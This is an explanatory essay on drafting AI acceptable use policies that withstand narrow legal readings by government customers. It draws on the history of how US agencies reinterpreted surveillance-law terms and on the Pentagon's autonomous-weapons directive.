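# Writing AI acceptable use policies that survive hostile legal interpretation by the customer

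## What an acceptable use policy is and how a customer can read around it

An acceptable use policy (AUP), also called a usage policy, is the part of an AI developer's terms that sets out what customers may not do with its models. Each prohibition is called a use restriction. For example, developers have written restrictions against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

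A policy usually accompanies technical controls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, protects the commercial version in three layers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and has users agree not to put Claude to uses "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready." The first two layers are part of what the industry calls a safety stack. A classifier, a program that screens what goes into or comes out of a model, either blocks a request or lets it pass, but a contract term has no effect until someone reads it and decides what it covers. That person may badly want to conclude that it doesn't cover the use in question.

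### How the policy becomes binding

Publishing a policy on a website is not enough to bind anyone. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository of downloadable models. It found an acceptable use policy for 106 of them, or 21.2%. It argues that even those policies may be unenforceable unless the developer writes them into the license, because a user has to agree to terms or at least have notice of them, and US courts have been skeptical of terms that sit behind a hyperlink. For example, Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under an open-source license that grants broad and unconditional rights, and the documentation posted with the models does not mention the policy. A customer accused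 of violating the policy could answer that it never agreed to it and that the license lets it use the model as it likes. A developer that hosts its own model can bind customers more easily, because it can require them to agree to the policy before it opens an account.

The terms that apply to a government customer depend on how the agency buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, set out the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Most often, a US agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. The vendor's standard terms, including the AUP, are then the starting point, and the vendor need not give the government wider rights than it gives other customers. The default terms also tend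 to stay in place when an agency switches on an AI feature in office software it already licenses, because changing them would mean reopening the whole deal. Agencies that order from the Schedule, a set of master agreements run by the General Services Administration (GSA), inherit whatever terms GSA accepted.

An agency can also negotiate every term. It can do this slowly under Part 15 of the regulation, or it can use an "other transaction," a type of agreement outside the regulation in which the two sides set the terms themselves. The Pentagon uses other transactions for research and prototypes, and in 2025 it signed ones worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

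In some sales, the developer and the government user have no contract with each other about the use in question. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a system built by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and the companies that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for that work were Anthropic's platform partners. A contract binds only those who sign it, so if the contractor does not pass a restriction on to the agency, the developer may have a complaint against the contractor but none against the agency. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that rights and restrictions end up scattered over several layers, so a developer's direct agreement with the government may not settle how soldiers use the model.

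The government can also try to reverse the defaults, as GSA did in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for civilian AI contracts. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would have given the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms. In the firm's example, a 200-person company selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though its only contract with the supplier was a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. GSA pulled back from the broad license in a revised draft that June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

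### Why a government is an unusual customer

Any large company has lawyers who can read a contract narrowly. A government agency can act on its lawyers' reading at once, as US agencies did with surveillance law after 2001, and a court may not review that reading for years, if ever.

A customer can also keep the vendor from finding out how it uses the model. The district court found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or read its prompts. The national security version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The contracts are also kept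 secret. The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages of contract papers, and the government had blacked out an entire section of OpenAI's headed "System Oversight."

A government customer also writes some of the rules that its contracts cite. Congress passes the statutes, but the president issues the executive orders on intelligence, and the Pentagon issues its own directive on autonomous weapons. The executive branch can therefore loosen its obligations to a vendor by amending those orders or that directive. A private customer can do the same with an internal policy only if the contract is tied to that policy.

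### One prohibition and its readers

Consider a one-sentence restriction: "The customer shall not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans." Suppose an agency buys a year of phone-location records for a whole city from a data broker. It then asks the model to list everyone who attended a certain political meeting, with their home addresses and the people they see most often. Most people would say the agency had breached the restriction.

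The agency's lawyer could argue otherwise. The lawyer could say that the agency did no surveillance because it intercepted nothing and followed no one, and only analyzed records it had bought on the open market. The lawyer could add that the query was not "mass" because it concerned one meeting, and that the agency was interested in a foreign group and the Americans just turned up in the results. These arguments are not frivolous. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) concedes the legal premise of the first one, that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

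In a hostile reading, the customer's lawyers interpret a restriction as permissively as they can defend. This does not require bad faith. When an agency asks its lawyer whether it may do something, the lawyer's job includes looking for a defensible argument that it may.

The lawyer has room to argue partly because "surveillance" can be a term of art, a word whose legal meaning differs from its ordinary one. Vendors who replace ordinary words with statutory ones should check what coverage they lose. In the surveillance statutes, "U.S. person" mainly means a citizen or lawful permanent resident. Using it instead of "Americans" makes the sentence more precise, but clearly excludes a foreign student who has lived in Ohio for six years.

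The vendor might write a bright-line term, which depends on facts fixed in advance and leaves little to judgment: "The customer shall not use the model to process location records of more than 1,000 people in the United States in any 30 days, however it obtained them." This wording removes the customer's arguments about purchase and about "mass," though somebody will still ask whether an advertising ID is a person. Or the vendor might write a standard, which leaves its application to later judgment: "The customer shall not use the model for surveillance without appropriate safeguards." The original sentence works more like a standard, although it looks like a bright line, because it puts no number on "mass."

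Someone has to apply whichever version the parties sign. Interpretive authority is the power to decide, with practical effect, what a term means and whether the customer has broken it. If the agency runs its query on a closed network and the vendor never hears of it, the agency has in practice decided that the policy allows the query, even if the contract sends disputes to a judge.

### Five ways a prohibition fails

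The simplest failure is a narrow definition. If a vendor defines surveillance as the interception of private communications, its ban doesn't cover anything the customer does with purchased records, and the vendor may not notice the gap. Leaving the word undefined is no safer. Tillipman points out that if a contract does not define "domestic surveillance," the parties may end up arguing over whether it covers only deliberate monitoring of U.S. persons or also information about them that a broader task produces incidentally.

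An intent requirement makes that argument easier for the customer to win. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, as the company amended it in March 2026, bars the "intentional" use of its system for domestic surveillance. Compliance then depends on how the customer describes the task, regardless of the effect on the people in the data. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the caveat was "the get out of jail free card right there." That is a little unfair to the drafters, because nobody would sign a contract under which every stray American name in an output counted as a breach, and the wording has to protect honest users somehow. Tillipman suggests narrower ways to do this, either by defining "intentional" to cover incidental results that the user could foresee or by setting procedures for handling such results when they appear.

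Qualifiers such as "appropriate," "reasonable" and "where feasible" are a less obvious problem because they turn a prohibition into a question of degree. An earlier passage that OpenAI published from the same agreement forbade "unconstrained" monitoring of U.S. persons' private information. A hostile reader could argue that a supervisor's signature or a 90-day limit on keeping the data is a constraint, so the ban doesn't cover monitoring with either one. "Appropriate human oversight" of a weapon is open to the same kind of reading if the contract does not state who must do what before the weapon fires.

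A restriction can also fail long after the parties sign it, if it refers to law that can change. Suppose a contract forbids whatever a named directive forbids. Unless it refers to the directive as it stood on a given date, a customer that issues the directive can rewrite its own obligation by amending it. OpenAI maintains that its agreement holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today." As Tillipman noted in Washington Technology, the published excerpt gives that claim only limited support. It cites the autonomous-weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but any words that would hold the Pentagon to that version are not in the excerpt. The risk is practical because in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive non-statutory requirements, which on their face include department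 directives. Even fixing the text would not remove the risk completely, because an agency can change how it interprets a rule without changing the wording.

The customer can also control the judgment itself. A restriction can have a broad definition, no intent requirement, no soft adjectives and a frozen reference, and still forbid little if the customer alone decides whether a given use falls under it. Tillipman describes the government as "the first and often only interpreter in the moment," with the vendor's remedy coming months or years after the use. This looks like the most serious of the five problems, since it can undo good drafting everywhere else, and it is also the one that drafting does least to fix. OpenAI's answer is technical. It runs the model only on its own cloud and claims "full discretion" over the safety stack, which would let it block a use without first winning an argument.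 The published terms leave open whether the Pentagon could then demand that OpenAI unblock a lawful use.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask the vendor to delete a restriction instead of reading around it. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He also gave the acquisition office 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Tillipman reads the first instruction as covering refusals and other technical guardrails as well as contract terms. That seems right, because a model that declines a lawful request is still constrained, even if the contract allows the use.

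The Pentagon had already made the demand of Anthropic in the fall of 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides broke publicly on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, although they kept negotiating contract language by email until March 4. The district court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld an exclusion under a separate statute in September. Hours after the February 27 break, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks that allows "all lawful purposes." Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive,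 Sam Altman, described the agreement as prohibiting domestic mass surveillance and requiring "human responsibility for the use of force."

The Pentagon argues that no private company should be able to veto lawful military operations, especially through ambiguous categories of use. A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the categories have so much gray area that the military would have to negotiate each use individually. Anthropic argues that the law has not caught up with what AI can assemble from data the government is already allowed to buy, and that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved.

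## How US agencies reinterpreted surveillance law

Real US government lawyers have made arguments like those of the lawyer in the location-data example. Since 2001, they have argued that an agency can hold data without having "collected" it, that nearly every American's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, and that the government does not "target" the Americans whose emails it stores and searches. Leaks, lawsuits and declassification have made many of these arguments public, along with the rules the lawyers were interpreting.

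Most of those rules come from two sources. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it wiretaps anyone in the United States for intelligence purposes. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers much of what FISA leaves out, chiefly spying abroad. The agencies write manuals to implement the order, the attorney general approves them, and the agencies' own lawyers interpret them.

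### "Collected"

The Department of Defense's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982) was the main manual for military intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), for more than three decades. An agency could collect information identifying a U.S. person only if it needed the information for an assigned function and the information fell into one of 13 categories, such as foreign intelligence. But information counted as "collected" only once an employee had received it for official use, and electronic data only when someone had "processed [it] into intelligible form." An agency could therefore record and store a conversation without having "collected" it under the manual's definition.

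The NSA's own directive, *Legal Compliance and U.S. Persons Minimization Procedures* (2011), known as USSID 18, had a different definition with a similar effect. It prints defined terms in capitals and defines "COLLECTION" as intentionally tasking or selecting identified nonpublic communications for processing aimed at a report or a permanent file. The entry for "TARGET" refers the reader to "COLLECTION." So when the directive forbids NSA to "intentionally COLLECT" Americans' communications, with exceptions, it restricts what analysts select, though a reader who didn't check the definitions would think it restricted what NSA takes in.

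The Defense Department taught its staff that gathering information did not by itself count as collecting it. An employee handbook that The Intercept (2014) published contrasted an Army dictionary, which defines collecting information as gathering it, with the department's 1982 manual, under which information counted as collected only after an employee had also received it for use and taken some further step.

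The definition came to public attention through James Clapper, then director of national intelligence. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a member of the Intelligence Committee, asked him whether NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over the records of all its customers' calls daily. Clapper told NBC that he and Wyden understood "collect" differently, and that to him it meant taking a book off the library shelf and reading it. Later that month he wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" because he had been thinking of the content of communications. The two explanations don't fit together well, so the episode is weak evidence that the definition led to his answer, though it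 did give him a respectable defense afterwards.

The Pentagon dropped the old definition when it rewrote the manual in 2016. Information now counts as collected when an agency receives it. The official reason, as Pellerin (2016) reported in *DoD Releases Update of Manual Governing Defense Intelligence Activities*, was to make time limits and deletion duties apply clearly and consistently. The new manual still excludes information that an employee only views in someone else's database without copying, saving or using it. The old wording also survived in USSID 18. That directive officially remained in force in January 2021, according to *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* (2021), although a newer annex outranked it and NSA was revising it.

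The 2016 definition matters to someone drafting a use restriction because it applies on receipt, which a log can record. Under the earlier wording, "processed into intelligible form," the agency chose whether and when to process the information, so it controlled when its own obligations began.

### "Exclusive means"

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized a program called Stellar Wind. It let the NSA intercept, without court orders, international calls and emails that the agency linked to terrorism, even when one end was in the United States. It also let the agency collect phone and internet metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when) in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) appeared to forbid the wiretapping. Federal law made FISA and the criminal wiretap statutes "the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance, and FISA allowed the president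 only 15 days of warrantless surveillance after a declaration of war.

John Yoo, of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, defended the program in a memo dated November 2, 2001, about a month after it started. The office's opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. Yoo argued that FISA was only a "safe harbor." On his reading, surveillance that followed the statute was certainly lawful, but surveillance outside it could be lawful too, because Congress had not clearly stated an intent to restrict the president in national security matters. Inspectors general from five agencies reported in 2009 that Yoo's analysis did not address the 15-day wartime provision or *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court's leading case on presidents who act against the will of Congress.

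Jack Goldsmith took over the office in late 2003 and found the reasoning unsound. His replacement memo of May 2004 relied on Congress's 2001 authorization of force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Goldsmith argued that intercepting enemy communications is a normal part of war, so Congress had implicitly authorized it. He would not defend the bulk collection of internet metadata, and he and the acting attorney general, James Comey, had refused to approve it in March 2004. Bush renewed the program without their approval, then stopped the metadata collection when they and other officials prepared to resign.

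In that renewal, the White House also defined "acquired" so that NSA acquired metadata only when it searched for and retrieved it, not when it stored everything. This matched the Defense Department's reading of "collected", and the White House used it to argue that earlier presidential orders had covered the bulk storage all along.

The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, and by early 2007 the administration had moved what was left of the program under orders from the surveillance court. In 2008 Congress amended FISA so that only an "express" statutory authorization could create a further exception to the exclusive-means rule. This rules out Goldsmith's argument, because an implied authorization is no longer enough. But better wording cannot stop a lawyer who accepts Yoo's broader suggestion that Congress lacks the power to restrict the president here at all, because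 that lawyer does not need to misread the statute.

### "Relevant"

In May 2006, the government brought its phone records program under the surveillance court. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain "any tangible things," such as business records, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant to an authorized investigation." In its secret *Memorandum of Law in Support of Application for Certain Tangible Things*, the government told the court that finding enemy operatives was one of its greatest challenges and that metadata analysis was among its most important tools. To support its request, it also pointed to an earlier secret order from the same court, under which NSA was already collecting internet metadata in bulk.

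The government argued that the complete set of call records was relevant under the statute because nobody can know in advance which calls will connect a terrorist to an unknown associate, and the search works only on a complete set. The court granted the order but did not write a full opinion on why the statute allowed this until August 2013, after Snowden's leak.

The court allowed analysts to search the records only with phone numbers that they had reasonable, articulable grounds to link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government disclosed that an automated system had been checking each day's incoming records against a list of phone numbers for more than two years. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list, only 1,935 had met the court's standard. NSA explained that it had understood the limit to cover only "archived" data, which did not yet include newly arrived records. Judge Reggie Walton replied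 that this reading of his court's orders "strains credulity."

In May 2015 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the government's reading of "relevant" in *ACLU v. Clapper*, calling it "unprecedented and unwarranted." The judges relied on the words around "relevant." The statute required relevance to "an authorized investigation," and the government was treating its whole counterterrorism effort as a single endless investigation. Congress had also excluded "threat assessments," the preliminary inquiries that precede an investigation, and that exclusion would mean little if the government could gather everything in case it proved useful later. In 2020, nearly five years after the program ended, the Ninth Circuit agreed that it had exceeded the statute.

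### A repair and its numbers

In June 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which kept the word "relevant" but also required the government to base each request on a "specific selection term." For phone records, the term had to identify an individual, an account or a personal device. Congress expressly ruled out using the name of a phone company or a broad area such as a state or a ZIP code to define a request for business records. With court approval, the government could get the records of a target's direct contacts and then of those contacts' contacts.

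The act also required annual public statistics, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published. The last column below shows the number of records per target.

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

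These figures overstate how many people the program affected. They count call and text records, including duplicates when two companies report the same call. Even so, the 2018 records involved about 19 million phone numbers. Following a target's contacts for two steps is enough to produce record totals of this size. If a target has 100 contacts and each of them has 100 more, the request reaches about 10,000 phones. At 1,300 records per phone, that makes 13 million records.

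So the new wording ended the daily delivery of whole companies' records, as Congress had intended. It did not cap the number of records collected, because it regulated only the starting point of a search. The Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021) makes the same distinction in its rules for signals intelligence outside FISA. It defines "bulk collection" as data acquired without discriminants such as identifiers or selection terms, and under that definition 534 million records from 40 targets are not bulk.

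In 2018 NSA announced that phone companies had been sending it records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting every record it had obtained under the act since 2015. It received more unauthorized records that October. NSA shut down the phone records program in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found that the program had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI new information.

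The repair was better drafted than you would guess from its numbers. Nobody seems to have argued that a phone company was a "personal device." The definite wording probably also helped NSA recognize that it held records it should not have. But restricting search terms doesn't limit how much data changes hands, so a drafter who wants to reduce the amount has to limit it directly.

### "Target" and "incidental"

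Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government obtain calls, emails and other messages from US companies without a court order for each person. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year. The government may not "intentionally target" a U.S. person or anyone known to be in the United States, and it may not target a foreigner abroad as a pretext for reaching a particular person in the United States. The government had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

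Any of those targets may write to Americans, and the agencies keep those messages as incidental collection. The Department of Defense's 2021 rules define a target as someone about whom the government "deliberately" seeks information. Collection of anyone else's messages is incidental "regardless of whether it is expected or reasonably anticipated to occur." These rules cover surveillance outside FISA, but the reasoning under Section 702 is much the same. The rules don't count foreseeable results as deliberate, whereas Tillipman proposes that "intentional" should include them. A vendor that leaves "intentional" undefined in a contract should expect a defense customer to know the Department's definition of incidental collection.

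The rules also treat someone whose location is unknown as a non-U.S. person unless there is specific information to the contrary. An American who hides their location online can therefore initially receive the weaker protections given to non-U.S. persons.

In 2011, the surveillance court had to decide whether NSA was "intentionally" acquiring domestic communications. NSA was copying some internet traffic as it crossed the US network, and it could not always separate a message to or from a target from other messages bundled with it. Judge John Bates estimated that NSA was acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year. The statute prohibited NSA from intentionally acquiring a message if it knew "at the time of acquisition" that everyone on it was in the United States. Because NSA's equipment could not determine this, Bates held that the agency had complied with the wording,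 although he wrote that it had "circumvented the spirit" of the provision. He separately found the rules for handling the messages deficient under the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and NSA tightened them. In 2017, NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice that had caused part of the problem.

Once an agency holds Americans' messages, it can search them by name or email address without a warrant. Agencies call this a U.S.-person query. Congress tightened the FBI's rules in April 2024, requiring agents to write down their reasons and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval first. The Justice Department must audit every such query.

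A dispute over the word "query" followed within months. One FBI system had a drop-down filter that let an agent pick a person who had been in touch with a target and read that person's messages. If picking a name only sorted results already on the agent's screen, it was not a new query and the rules on queries did not apply. The Justice Department eventually concluded that each selection ran a new search, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records. The FBI turned the filter off, but the department lacked the historical data to check whether the earlier searches had been proper.

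The same opinion contrasts two phrases in FISA. Foreign intelligence information must "relate to" the country's ability to protect itself against threats such as terrorism or drug trafficking, but if it concerns a U.S. person, it must be "necessary to" that ability. The government read "relates to" so broadly that nearly anything bearing on the drug trade would qualify. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted this reading, citing the phrase's broad ordinary meaning and the deference it owed to the executive. The court had approved similar procedures in September 2024, before the government told it how broadly the government read the phrase.

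"Necessary" was harder for the agencies to interpret broadly. In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new drug-trafficking program, partly because the agencies' procedures for searching Americans' data did not expressly acknowledge the stricter "necessary" standard. The court approved a new version that April, according to ODNI. The statute had contained both phrases for decades, and the stricter one mattered here because the court required the procedures to reflect it.

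### Purchased data

The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a phone company. Chief Justice Roberts called the ruling narrow and wrote that it did not consider collection techniques "involving foreign affairs or national security."

Police had compelled the phone company to hand over Carpenter's records. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence-analysis service, bought phone-location data instead. In a January 2021 memo to Wyden's office, it wrote that it "does not construe the *Carpenter* decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying commercial data or using it for intelligence. The data covered devices worldwide, including in the United States. The agency kept the US data separate, required internal approval to search it, and had given that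 approval five times in two and a half years. It read the law permissively but used the data fairly sparingly, and only its own policy required that restraint.

Under the Defense Department's 1982 manual, agencies could collect publicly available information about U.S. persons, and were supposed to prefer it as the least intrusive kind. In 2011, NSA defined such information as material published for the public, available on request, seen by a casual observer or shared at an open meeting. The 2016 manual made the definition of "collected" stricter, but it also expanded publicly available information to include material available to the public "by subscription or purchase." This put purchased data in the most permissive category.

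No court has squarely decided whether an intelligence agency may buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to require a court order, but the Senate did not take it up. That May, ODNI issued a policy framework for sensitive commercial data. The framework adds internal reviews, but an executive-branch official can amend or withdraw it. The purchase argument has therefore held up better than the others in this section, because courts have not rejected it and Congress has not banned the purchases. A contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance would probably allow the location query in the earlier example.

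### Why the readings lasted

The government collected phone records in bulk for nine years under its interpretation of the word "relevant" in Section 215 before an appeals court examined the word. Secrecy explains much of the delay. The public text of the law did not reveal how the government interpreted it, and people could not object to an interpretation they had never heard of. Even within the government, the White House initially refused to let NSA's general counsel read the Yoo memo that justified the agency's surveillance.

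The surveillance court usually hears only the government. A phone company could have challenged an order for its customers' records, but when the court finally explained its reasoning in August 2013, it noted that no company had. In 2015, Congress let the court appoint outside lawyers as advisers, and they must now take part in every annual Section 702 review, according to staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Their participation is only a limited check. They argued for the plain and ordinary meaning of the foreign-intelligence definition, but the court still preferred the government's broad one.

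People outside the government struggled to get their challenges heard in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared surveillance under Section 702, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. The ACLU could sue over phone records only because Snowden's leak concerned a company it used. Criminal defendants have had a better chance, but the process has been slow. The government arrested Agron Hasbajrami on terrorism charges in 2011 and told him only in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty, that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. A federal judge ruled in late 2024 that the searches of his messages had required a warrant, but let the government keep the evidence. When the Congressional Research Service published *United States v. Hasbajrami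 and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), it was still unsettled whether other courts would follow.

The agencies' manuals also assign interpretation to people with an interest in the answer. Under the 1982 manual, "all questions of interpretation" went to the lawyers who advised the agency, and unresolved ones went to more senior lawyers in the same department. Under the 2021 rules, questions go first to NSA's general counsel, and nobody outside the government can enforce the rules. An adviser who works daily with people trying to prevent attacks will feel the harm of refusing them more sharply than the harm of a loose definition. Goldsmith and Comey are remembered partly because refusing was unusual.

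The 1982 manual instructed readers to interpret the procedures according to their stated purpose, much as an anti-avoidance clause would. But that purpose was both to let the agencies work effectively and to protect Americans' rights, and the agency's lawyer decided how to balance the two. Vendors sometimes put similar statements of purpose at the start of a usage policy. Such a statement is unlikely to restrain the customer much if it names two competing aims and the customer interprets it.

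### The agencies' defense

Officials respond that they did not act alone. By mid-2013, 14 judges of the surveillance court had approved the phone-records program on 34 occasions, which makes it hard to call the program lawless. The main reply is that those judges had heard only the government's side, and that the government lost in both appeals courts that ruled on the statute after hearing opposing counsel. But the government's reading was not absurd, since a federal trial judge in New York upheld it in December 2013 with the ACLU arguing against it.

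Officials also argue that Congress knew about the program when it renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Before the renewals, the Justice Department gave the intelligence committees classified papers describing the program to share with other members, but the House committee did not share the 2011 paper. The Second Circuit declined to infer that Congress had endorsed a secret interpretation by renewing a public text. That seems right, since many of those voting did not know what the interpretation was.

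The agencies' most sympathetic defense is that technology caused some of the problems. The internet already bundled messages together, and phone companies sent NSA wrong records that it had not asked for. A coding error, rather than a hostile reading of the law, left about 72 million items in one FBI system past their deletion deadline, including some collected under Section 702. Technical problems can explain why an agency receives too much data, but they don't by themselves justify keeping the excess or taking years to report it. Bates complained in 2011 that the government had for the third time in less than three years disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program.

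Defenders of Section 702 add that the rules now work. The FBI's U.S.-person queries fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, with 98.5% compliance, according to oversight board figures cited by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The board worried that agents had become reluctant to run even proper searches, which is a real drawback of strict wording. The surveillance court's figures are similar, with 31 of 4,732 queries breaking the standard in one set of Justice Department audits. *FISA Section 702* (2026), by the Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, objects that nobody counted or audited the searches made through the filter, so neither the decline nor the compliance rate can be relied on. That objection looks sound, at least for 2024, but it doesn't show that the uncounted searches were abusive, and nobody can now find out whether they were.

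These cases don't show how often government lawyers stretch a rule, because they became public only when someone leaked, sued or complained. The public record omits most memos in which a lawyer read a restriction fairly and told the agency to stop, but it also omits stretched readings that remain secret. The cases do show that capable lawyers adopted certain readings, acted on them, and in several instances persuaded judges. That is enough reason for a drafter to test a clause against the same kinds of interpretation.

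### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued. Court orders issued before the repeal stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had approved another year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). An agreement that incorporated "FISA" by name in 2025 would now refer to a statute whose largest surveillance program has been repealed but still operates under the earlier court orders.

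The March ruling was still secret in early December. Wyden (2026) told senators in June that it "describes serious abuses" affecting Americans, and that the administration had missed the May 15 deadline that the Intelligence Committee's leaders set for publishing it. Press accounts connect the ruling to filtering tools like the one the FBI switched off in 2025. The Daily Caller News Foundation, relaying New York Times reporting, said the court barred the FBI, CIA and NSA from using such filters to examine the messages of specific people in contact with foreigners. If that is accurate, the dispute over what counts as a "query" continued for a year after the FBI switched off its tool, and came to involve the CIA and NSA too.

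In spring 2026 Wyden wrote that "multiple administrations have relied on a secret legal interpretation" of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. He was referring to a different classified opinion from the March ruling, according to sources quoted in Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* recalls that he gave a similar warning about the Patriot Act in 2011, and the phone-records program proved him right. His record is a reason to take the new warning seriously, but nobody outside the government can tell which word is in dispute without seeing the text.

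Supporters of Section 702 hoped to attach its renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Opponents want a warrant requirement for searching Americans' messages and a ban on buying data to avoid that requirement. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance in place of the lapsed law. Any such order would have to comply with the exclusive-means rule that Congress strengthened in 2008.

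## How governments have defined autonomous weapons and the limits on force

Most of the surveillance disputes were over words Congress wrote, but the main US rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive mostly sets conditions for building and using these weapons. It does not ban weapons that fire without a human decision, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects the same mistake in news coverage. So a developer that wants to forbid autonomous weapons cannot do it by citing the directive.

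### What counts as autonomous

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the directive, and its key words are "without further intervention by an operator." The definition includes weapons that a person watches and could stop, as long as the weapon can pick a target and fire without more input. The 2012 version said "a human operator," as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive later dropped "human," but the change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

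A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not just a model of tank. Within that limit, the software can find, track and identify potential targets, rank them, decide when to fire and steer the missile to its target.

The department defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what it intends them to do, so the same drone could meet both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone." A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review as long as the department doesn't intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

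This requirement depends on intent, so it has the weakness that Tillipman identified in the surveillance clauses, but the directive reduces that weakness in two ways. Acquisition rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, which at least gives auditors a written record to examine. Commanders also may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way without specific approval.

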